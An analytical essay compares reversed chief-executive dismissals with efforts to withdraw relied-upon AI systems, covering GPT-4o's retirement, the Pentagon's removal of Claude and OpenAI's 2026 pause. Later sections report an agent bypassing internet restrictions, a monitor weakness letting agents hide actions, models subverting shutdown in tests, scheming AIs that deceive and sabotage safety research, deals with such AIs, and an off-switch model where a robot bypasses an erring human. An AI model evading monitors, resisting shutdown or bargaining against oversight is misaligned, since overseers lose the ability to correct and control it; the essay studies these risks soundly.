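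Boards appear to expect a larger loss from losing a chief executive than shareholders do. Taylor inferred from boards' behaviour a replacement cost of about 6% of assets, whereas a chief executive's sudden death reduced market value by roughly 1% on average. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because assets differ from market value and Taylor's figure also includes directors' discomfort and any fear of defections. But a board that keeps its chief executive because it expects a heavy loss never sees how a successor would have performed, so it has little chance to discover that its estimate was too high.

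## What separates dismissals that hold from those that are undone

This table lists ten dismissals and forced exits, starting with the three that ended with the leader back in charge within about two months. A dash means the published accounts leave the point unclear. Most dashes concern the leader's outside option, because leaders rarely publicise offers they turn down.

| Case | Who held the votes | Successor ready and supportive | Leader's outside option | Staff's outside option | Investors' side | Reasons made public | Outcome |
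|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The directors; no owners | No, she worked for his return | Microsoft or a new company | Jobs at Microsoft | Leader's | One vague sentence | Back in 5 days |
| Virginia, 2012 | A board the governor appoints | No, he suspended his acceptance | – | Individual posts elsewhere | Leader's (donors) | Vague for 11 days | Back in 16 days |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Cousins, 50.5% | Two outsiders, ready | Buying the company | None as a group | Divided | Withholding information | Back after a buyout |
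| Market Basket, 2025 | Sisters, 61.2% | Yes | – | None as a group | Board's | Planning a stoppage | Held |
| Allegro, 2012 | Klaassen, bound by an agreement | Yes | – | – | Board's | – | Held |
| Apple, 1985 | Many shareholders; Jobs 11% | Yes | His own company | A few jobs with him | Board's | Only a reorganisation | Held; five staff left with him |
| Saatchi, 1994 | Outside shareholders | Partly; the acting chairman left | His own agency | Jobs at his agency | Board's | Shareholders' complaints | Held; clients and staff left |
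| TCW, 2009 | Société Générale | Yes, a whole team | His own firm | Jobs at his firm | Board's | Threat to leave (disputed) | Held; $25bn withdrawn |
| Uber, 2017 | Kalanick and two allies | No | – | No joint offer | Divided | Scandals already known | Resigned, then fought on |
| WeWork, 2019 | Neumann | Two executives | – | No joint offer | Board's | Failed share offering | Paid to give up control |

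### Testing each condition

Voting power protected leaders less than one might expect. Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes at WeWork and still left. Sam Altman and Teresa Sullivan could not outvote their boards, yet both returned. Who supported the directors mattered more. OpenAI's board had no owner to support it. The governor of Virginia threatened to ask all the members of the University of Virginia's board to resign, though he never told them which way to decide, according to *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors. The cousins who controlled Market Basket in 2014 supported their directors until they agreed on a price for their shares, whereas in 2025 the company was not for sale.

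A dismissal can hold without a ready successor, and having one does not guarantee that it will. Uber went ten weeks without a successor to Travis Kalanick, and he still did not return. Arthur T. Demoulas came back to Market Basket in 2014 although the company had two successors in place. TCW was the best prepared and still lost more than 40 employees, although its new team gave clients a reason to stay.

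Virginia's board had prepared least. The rector, Helen Dragas, announced Sullivan's departure and a week later asked Carl Zeithaml whether he wanted the presidency. He agreed only to be interim president. Dragas also lost the support of the provost, John Simon. On 14 June he co-signed a statement calling the board's action "resolute and authoritative", but three days later he told a faculty meeting that he now wondered whether he and the board shared the same values. The chair of the Faculty Senate told the AAUP, which represents professors, that this speech galvanised the vote of no confidence. The board declined to meet the AAUP's investigators, so their account may be one-sided, but Simon spoke in front of hundreds of people. Losing a deputy's support does not always undo a dismissal, however. Maurice Saatchi's dismissal held even though the company's acting chairman resigned to join him.

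Leaders who had good alternatives usually took them. Jobs, Saatchi and Jeffrey Gundlach all started companies, and none returned within weeks. Sullivan did not bargain; she had agreed to resign, and she told the board she had played no part in the campaign to keep her.

A dismissal can also be reversed without a rival employer ready to take the staff as a group. Market Basket's workers had no such employer in 2014. The Washington Times (2012) reported that other universities were looking to poach unhappy professors from Virginia, and American School & University's *University of Virginia president is reinstated* mentions talk of mass defections. But these professors would have gone one at a time to different places. In all three reversals, the people causing the disruption were willing to end it if the leader came back, unlike most of those who had followed Saatchi and Gundlach to new jobs.

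The investors' column comes closest to separating the dismissals that held from those that were undone. All six dismissals that the main investors supported held, and both leaders whom the main funders supported returned. Where investors were divided, the dismissal held at Uber but was undone at Market Basket in 2014. But investors may follow a revolt as well as cause one. Virginia's fundraising foundations called for Sullivan's return on 23 June, two days after the deans did, and Microsoft made its public offer after OpenAI employees had begun offering to resign.

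Vague reasons are common in reversals but do not explain them. Market Basket's board gave a specific reason in 2014 and lost, while Apple described removing Jobs from his division as part of a reorganisation, and that decision lasted. Timing may matter more than detail. Dragas published ten reasons on 21 June and conceded that "we did the right thing, the wrong way", but Zeithaml suspended his acceptance the next day. Non-disparagement agreements usually protect a board from a departing leader's criticism, but *Minutes of the Special Meeting of the Full Board of Visitors* (Harris, 2012) records Dragas's explanation that non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements with Sullivan had delayed a detailed statement until it was too late.

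The reversals are the only cases in which most of the people the organisation depended on, or those who spoke for them, wanted the leader back and somebody outside the board could make it happen. That outsider was the governor at Virginia, Microsoft at OpenAI, and a family at Market Basket that could buy out the other owners. At Uber, Kalanick and his allies had enough power to force his return, but only about 8% of employees asked for it. Demoulas had loyal staff in 2025 but no way to buy the company. That may also be why the staff stayed quiet, so the two conditions may not be independent.

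### How little ten cases can prove

The table has six conditions. If each is simply present or absent, there are

2⁶ = 64

possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. The two Market Basket cases are not even independent, because the second board had studied the first.

It is also easy to find a pattern after the fact. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair can occur in four ways (both present, both absent, or only one of the two), which makes 60 patterns to look through. Suppose that coin flips had filled in every column. A given pattern would then fit all three reversals and none of the other seven cases with probability (1/4)³ × (3/4)⁷. On average, the number of patterns that fit perfectly would be

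60 × (1/4)³ × (3/4)⁷ = 0.125

So a meaningless table would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of showing a perfect pattern. The real chance of a coincidence is higher, because the demand for the leader's return is not one of the six columns and stands out only to someone who already knows how the cases ended. The pattern is plausible because it fits what is known about how revolts spread, but ten cases cannot confirm it.

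### Four different outcomes

People may say a dismissal failed when the leader returned, when the leader left and damaged the company, when the company had to pay the leader to go, or when the board never dared to try. Each has different consequences.

When a dismissed leader returns, the board loses authority, but the people who voted for dismissal do not all suffer equally. Three of the four OpenAI directors lost their seats, while the Market Basket cousins received $1.6 billion. Dragas kept her seat, and the Virginia legislature confirmed her for another term in January 2013, but her board changed its rules to require a two-thirds vote of the full board to remove a president. A revolt does not have to weaken a company, either. Laster, the judge in the 2025 case, found that the 2014 walkout ultimately strengthened customers' loyalty to Market Basket.

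The boards at Saatchi and TCW got the change they wanted but lost business because of it. Whether that counts as failure depends on how the firms would have done had they kept their leaders, which nobody can observe. WeWork's investors paid for control, which can be a good bargain even when the sum looks outrageous.

The table has no row for boards that never try to dismiss an executive, because they leave no event to study. The closest example is Saatchi's board, which nearly removed Maurice in March 1994 but did not do so until December, nine months later. If Taylor's estimate of how rarely boards fire executives is even roughly right, never trying may be the most common of the four outcomes and the most expensive in total.

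A rule that makes rash dismissals harder can also block a dismissal that most of the board supports. Under Virginia's two-thirds rule, six members of a 17-member board can keep a president whom the other 11 want to replace.

### The dismissals nobody hears about

These ten cases are in the table because people wrote about them, and people write about dismissals that go wrong. Suppose that boards dismiss 1,000 chief executives and reinstate five within weeks. All five reversals become famous, but only one in 100 of the other 995 dismissals does. Someone who collects famous cases will find five reversals and about ten dismissals that held:

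5 ÷ (5 + 10) = 33%

The true reversal rate is 0.5%, so the three reversals out of ten dismissals in the table overstate the risk an ordinary board faces.

The 1,023 dismissals that Gentry and colleagues found at S&P 1500 companies come to about 54 a year. None of the ten cases is among them, because two happened before 2000 and the others involved organisations outside the index. An update, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), covers more years but uses the same source, a database of executives at large listed companies. Because the famous cases and the systematic record cover different kinds of organisation, a director of an ordinary listed company has less to fear than one might conclude from the famous cases, but the record is a poor guide for a private company that depends on a few sought-after people.

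The record would also miss most quick reversals. Gentry and colleagues began with 6,575 possible changes of chief executive and discarded 2,434 as non-events, including cases where the chief executive was still in office. A chief executive dismissed and reinstated within weeks would probably have counted as a non-event. A second dataset, *Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over fiscal years 1992-2020*, compares who was in charge at the start of each year. Altman was chief executive at the start of both 2023 and 2024, so his dismissal would not appear even if OpenAI had been a listed company. The dataset also leaves out years with a buyout, which would have excluded Market Basket's reversal.

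Quiet dismissals that worked are missing for another reason. Many companies present them as voluntary to protect the executive's severance and retirement benefits, according to earlier research quoted by Gentry and colleagues. Gentry and colleagues also coded departures as voluntary unless they found evidence to the contrary. If a board dismissed its chief executive but agreed on a graceful exit and a friendly press release, their data could easily record the departure as a retirement.

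No published count of reversals within weeks seems to exist.

### Chief executives who come back

*Boomerang CEOs*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the largest study of chief executives who returned to their old post after any length of time. The study found 167 of them at S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017, about 2.6% of the 6,429 chief executives that Fortune (2020) says it covered. Founders made up 4% of all the chief executives but 44% of those who returned.

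Most of these returns were not reversals in the sense used here. Companies usually recalled a former leader because the successor had got into trouble. Vail, which runs ski resorts, did so in 2025 after a strike, a loss of market share and an activist investor's campaign against the successor, according to Fortune (2025). Steve Jobs, cited as the classic example in both the study and Fortune, had never been Apple's chief executive before he came back.

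The time these leaders spent away also suggests that quick reversals are rare. The research firm Insightia found that 35 companies in the Russell 3000 had reappointed a former chief executive since 2018 (Fortune, 2023). The average absence was two years and four months, though a few may have been very short.

These figures allow a rough upper limit. By exechange's count, companies in the same index forced out at least 48 chief executives a year, or at least 240 between 2018 and 2022. Even if all 35 returning leaders had been victims of a dismissal, there would have been only one return for every seven forced exits:

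240 ÷ 35 = 6.9

The true figure must be much lower, since many of the best-known executives who returned, including Howard Schultz at Starbucks and Michael Dell, had stepped down voluntarily.

Returning leaders have mostly done badly. In the study of 167 returning leaders, their companies' annual stock performance was 10.1% worse on average than that of companies whose leaders were in their first stint. The gap remained when the researchers compared them with other chief executives hired in a crisis. Insightia's figures are less negative, with share prices rising at 16 of the 35 companies and falling at 19.

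The researchers' main explanation is that markets, competitors and customers change while a leader is away, so old experience loses its value. They found much worse results in fast-changing industries, which is consistent with this explanation. But little can have changed at OpenAI in five days or at Virginia in 16, so the poor record of returning chief executives is weak evidence about how a leader will perform after a quick reversal.

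## Three attempts to withdraw AI systems that people relied on

OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman five days after dismissing him in 2023. In August 2025 it removed the AI model GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it about a day later. It retired the model again six months after that and did not reverse the decision. In 2026 the US Defense Department took more than seven months to stop using Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In September of that year, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days.

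### GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026

ChatGPT can run on several models, and OpenAI alone decides which ones to offer. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, and many users protested, some because they relied on the old model for creative work and others because they liked its warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

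OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It restored the model for subscribers but not for free users. Subscribers could cancel, so their complaints threatened the company's income. Giving in was also easy, because OpenAI still had the model and could offer it alongside GPT-5.

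On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had more personality, gave better help with creative ideas and let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

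The 0.1% makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. Only paying subscribers could choose a model, as *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes, but the percentage appears to count all users. If 5% of users paid, to take an invented figure, the share of subscribers choosing GPT-4o would be

0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also measures only how many people chose the model, not how much it mattered to them.

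Still, OpenAI was in a much stronger position the second time. In August, users had to switch to a model that many of them disliked. By February, they had spent six months adapting, OpenAI had copied some of what they missed, and most had moved to newer models. OpenAI also gave two weeks' notice and kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into their own software, so people with enough technical skill could keep using it.

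It is hard to tell how much the better replacements contributed, because some users would have stopped using an older model anyway. OpenAI also retired one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It now offers temporary access to some older models to organisations that rely on them, as its page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes.

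### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, was a customer and did not own the system it wanted to remove. The government had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to have its tools in agencies doing classified work. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

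Much of the department's use of Claude was through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the technology company Palantir that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, describes how officials used Claude and other models to identify possible targets and prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

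The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official argued in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the boundaries of these categories were unclear. The official said the department could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that law and policy already barred both uses. He added that people had to put some trust in the armed forces, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

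The argument for Anthropic's limits is that surveillance law predates this kind of AI. The Pentagon can already collect a great deal of information about people, from social media posts to gun permits, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) points out, and AI could make it far easier to use that information against civilians. A practice can therefore be lawful because legislators never imagined anyone could do it on such a scale.

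Both sides had a reasonable concern. A military commander needs to know that software will work during an operation, and elected governments usually decide how to use lawful weapons without asking the manufacturer. But a supplier can refuse to sell a product for purposes it considers dangerous, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

The negotiations collapsed on 27 February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department and other agencies that used Claude six months to phase them out (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a penalty usually reserved for companies from hostile countries. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal while Hegseth was posting the announcement (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic,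 labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

The department could have stopped using Claude without this designation. The designation also let Hegseth keep Claude out of contractors' work for the department, which put pressure on companies that had no part in the dispute.

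### Removing Claude during a war

The day after Hegseth set the six-month deadline, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces were using Claude in the campaign through Maven, and sources told the Washington Post that the forces would keep using it until a replacement was ready, McNamee reported. On 17 March the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

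Removal was slow, according to Scientific American, because technicians had to take Claude out of each system separately and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified data. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who is now an analyst at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon took "months and months and months". People who had worked with Claude for months had also learned how it tended to go wrong, and would have to learn a new model's weaknesses.

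Parts of the armed forces moved faster. Rozouvan and Barton (2026) report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven. The department signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI for other models.

The six months ended in late August with Claude still in use. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September or the first days of October, including for operations against Iran. They said staff had used it throughout the dispute, particularly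 for intelligence work and partly through Maven.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Michael had an interest in showing that the transition was going well, and several of the BBC's sources, who included contractors, were anonymous. The department may have moved its main work on Maven while some users kept access to Claude, but nobody has confirmed this.

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and 39 days after his original deadline.

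Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever happened with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official's main complaint, however, was that the government's platform could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is not a fair test of the models.

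### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Federal district court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
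| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's action "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis to believe it would sabotage its model.

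The appeals court in Washington did not dispute Lin's reading of the first law, but its majority held that FASCSA does not require a hostile motive. The government had shown that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear deaths if the model would not cooperate during an operation.

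Some of this evidence was weaker than it sounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

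The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the appeals court's majority concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that the department had skipped legally required procedures but held that this made no difference.

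Seventeen former national security officials made that procedural failure central to a brief they filed in support of Anthropic on 20 October. They argued that the department had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards, since the formal determination came four days after Hegseth's announcement. They also warned that AI companies would hesitate to build in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

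The department's continued use of Claude weakens its claim of an urgent risk but doesn't refute it. A department can consider a system unsafe to depend on in the long term and still think that switching it off in the middle of a war would be worse.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive branch. Until the court agrees, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

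ChatGPT subscribers complained about losing GPT-4o. Military staff at the Defense Department kept using Claude, which they found valuable, and Anthropic defended its contract terms in court. There are no reports that either model did anything to prevent its own removal. Claude's refusals to carry out particular requests gave the department a reason to remove it sooner.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

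In September 2026 an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks by itself) got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a model after training, and tool use means letting it do things such as run programs or search the web.

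OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake for 20 September.

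In August the company had already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, saying that its safeguards "must stay ahead" of the growing risks of developing and testing models internally, as quoted by Constellation Research. It also introduced automated monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run, even without proof that something is wrong, Fortune (2026) reported.

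OpenAI does not seem to have published what the September pause cost. The 11-day September pause and the two-week August pause total 25 days, about 7% of a year, although they covered different work. The ongoing monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, so work that once needed 1,000 processors would need about 1,200.

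Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It also barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

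OpenAI could pause so quickly because it owned the models, controlled the computers and employed the people who would have to wait. It did not need a court's permission or a replacement approved for classified data. The pause was also temporary, so researchers who disliked it could expect to get their models back. Customers seem to have kept their access, since reports of the restart describe the resumed use as internal. If so, OpenAI faced no protest like the one over GPT-4o.

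Competition was the main pressure against pausing. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that Anthropic had argued in August that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue without a pause. A company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and the loss grows each week. OpenAI's 11-day pause therefore shows that a developer can stop briefly, but it is weak evidence that a developer would accept a pause of several months.

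### Dependence inside the developers

A pause also becomes more disruptive as developers rely on AI to do their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged, or accepted into its shared software, in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure measures the quantity of code, not its difficulty or importance, and is not direct evidence about OpenAI.

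Losing Claude would not necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its output, because engineers could go back to writing code themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team wrote 100 lines a day by hand and now merges 250 with AI, of which the AI writes 200, or 80%. Without the AI, the team would return to 100 lines, and its output would fall by

1 − 100 ÷ 250 = 60%

The loss would be larger if the engineers were out of practice or did not understand the code the AI had written. It would be smaller if they could switch to another company's model, but a developer that pauses because of a general safety problem may have reason to distrust that model too.

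## What carries over from executives to an AI that is hard to replace

A company can measure how much of its output depends on an AI by switching the system off for a week. Boards can seldom test a chief executive this way. Market Basket's directors managed it only by suspending Arthur T. Demoulas, who fought them in public.

### Measuring the loss

An organisation can also replace an AI on part of its work. Suppose an insurer randomly assigns 1,000 claims to its usual AI and another 1,000 to trained staff using a second system. If the first group costs £20 per claim to settle and the second £26, with equally few mistakes, replacing the AI would cost about £6 more per claim. Random assignment avoids the main problem in research on dismissals, which is that boards tend to replace leaders after bad years.

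A developer thinking of withdrawing a popular model can first remove access for 1% of subscribers and count how many cancel. Such a trial doesn't need the secrecy that kept Allegro's directors from asking the staff how they would react.

Short trials without the AI can make it look harder or easier to replace than it is. Staff may put off difficult work until the AI returns, as colleagues may do when a chief executive is in hospital, and this makes a permanent replacement look worse than it would be. But staff who learned the job before the AI arrived can cover for it this year, and perhaps not in five years. A second system that handles a tenth of the work in a test may also be unable to handle all of it.

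### Successors that share a fault

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI, and physical access to it, and still find intervention too damaging because it has no workable alternative. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise, and tested transition procedures. It offers no data, but the Defense Department's slow withdrawal from Claude is consistent with this argument.

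In some ways succession is easier to arrange for software than for executives. A second system can do the same work alongside the first for months, without the risk that it will leave, as a human successor might, because promotion is taking too long.

But a successor built from the same underlying model may have the same fault. Suppose each of two systems has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both systems have one is

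1% × 1% = 0.01%

If the second system shares the first one's fault half the time, the chance is

1% × 50% = 0.5%

which is 50 times as high. TCW avoided a similar problem with Jeffrey Gundlach's deputy by buying a team from another firm. The equivalent for an AI is a model from another developer, although two developers may have trained their models on much of the same text.

If an AI that people depend on shuts itself down, going back to an older version may not help. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses giving an AI the goal of switching itself off, so that it would do so if it ever became capable of escaping its restrictions. One risk he considers is that people come to depend on the system before it finds a way to shut down. They could return to a slightly less capable predecessor. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had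 made the shutdown possible, the predecessor might now be able to shut itself down too.

Trained staff are the least likely to share a model's faults, but they are slow and expensive, and they lose their skill unless they practise.

### Narrower permissions

Apple could remove Steve Jobs from the Macintosh division or leave him in charge of it, with few options in between. The operator of an AI can restrict it much more precisely, for example by letting it read files but not change them, or prepare payments but not send them. The operator can also restore each permission separately if the restriction turns out to be unnecessary.

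Jobs resented his smaller role and recruited five colleagues for a new company. An AI may not feel resentment, but experiments can test whether it would act to keep its role. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) reports that researchers have found that some advanced models in simple test environments occasionally subvert a shutdown mechanism when their task is unfinished.

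Permissions control only what an AI does directly. If a manager accepts nearly all of an AI's recommendations because nobody has time to check them, removing the AI's power to act leaves its real authority almost intact. An AI with read-only access to documents that chooses which intelligence reports an officer sees may have more influence than one that can send emails.

### Who has somewhere else to go

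A model has no job market. It cannot threaten to join a competitor, and nobody has to match another company's offer to keep it.

The people and companies around the AI do have outside options. A vendor with many other customers can refuse one customer's terms, and may go to court, as Anthropic did. Users who dislike a replacement can switch to a competitor's product.

Copies are a harder problem. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable computers can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it. Unlike a dismissed executive, who can start one new firm, the model can run in thousands of places at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions how far models could spread before an off switch became infeasible.

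### What could anyone offer an AI?

Companies often pay executives to leave quietly. Some researchers think developers should also be ready to make deals with AI systems, though mostly to get honesty and help rather than a quiet exit. They have in mind deals with a "schemer", a system that secretly pursues its own aims, when it is too weak to expect to get its way by force.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how a developer might make a deal with an AI. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI would show how it had deceived its developers, report security weaknesses and stop sabotaging safety research. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that developers should explain the situation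 to their AIs and offer them alternatives to working.

Such an AI might accept because its alternatives are poor. It can expect more capable systems to replace it soon, and successors with different aims would have little reason to help it. The argument fails if the successors share its aims, because the AI could then do better by helping them take control. Redwood Research suggests changing the training data between generations to make shared aims less likely, which might also reduce the risk that a successor has the same fault.

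A more powerful AI would cost far more. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI that cares only about its average result and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. The price falls if the AI dislikes risk. If it valued resources by their square root, a quarter of them would be as good as the gamble:

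√0.25 = 0.5

With a 1% chance of success, a company would have to offer the first AI just over 1% of the universe and the second 0.01%. No company owns even 0.01% of the universe, so it would be promising something it might never be able to deliver.

The AI would also have to believe the promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control most of what an AI sees, which makes it hard for the AI to judge whether an offer is real. Researchers also regularly test models in invented situations. Adam Neumann sued when SoftBank stopped paying his consulting fee, but an AI cannot sue over a broken promise because it is not a legal person.

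*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* finds that the people negotiating with an AI may lack the authority to promise what it wants, and that they cannot check some of the AI's promises, such as not trying to seize power later. The paper therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as a payment for evidence of past deception that researchers can verify immediately.

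Even a payment of that kind might backfire. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* warns that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Critics of severance pay similarly complain that it rewards failure. Peter Salib, a law professor who thinks AIs should have the right to own property and make contracts, told Transformer that confessing could still be a bad deal for the AI, because its developers might then modify it or decide not to release it. It is also unclear whether an agreement with one running copy of a model would bind the others.

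There is a little evidence from one experiment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it opposed. Some of their offers included up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to bring its objections to Fish did. Newer versions have long since replaced that model, and nobody asked it to accept its own removal. The result still gives some reason to try hearing an AI's objections before offering it money.

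### The off-switch game

Conitzer writes that an off switch protects people only if they can judge when to use it and then act on that judgement. He thinks we can't assume they will do either, partly because they may be tempted to keep enjoying what the AI provides. A simple model can quantify that temptation.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering an action on a human's behalf. It has three choices:

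- act at once, bypassing the human;
- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off;
- switch itself off.

Switching the robot off is worth zero to the human. She knows what the robot's proposed action is worth to her, so she switches the robot off if the action is worth less than zero and otherwise lets it go ahead. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure how much she would value the action.

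Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the action being worth 10 and a 40% chance on it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

because the human stops the harmful action. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that already knew the action's value would learn nothing by waiting. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the same conclusion in a version where the human sends the AI messages about her preferences. The result also depends on the human's judgement. With these numbers, the robot should bypass a human who chooses wrongly more than 40% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to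 the toddler it is taking to preschool.

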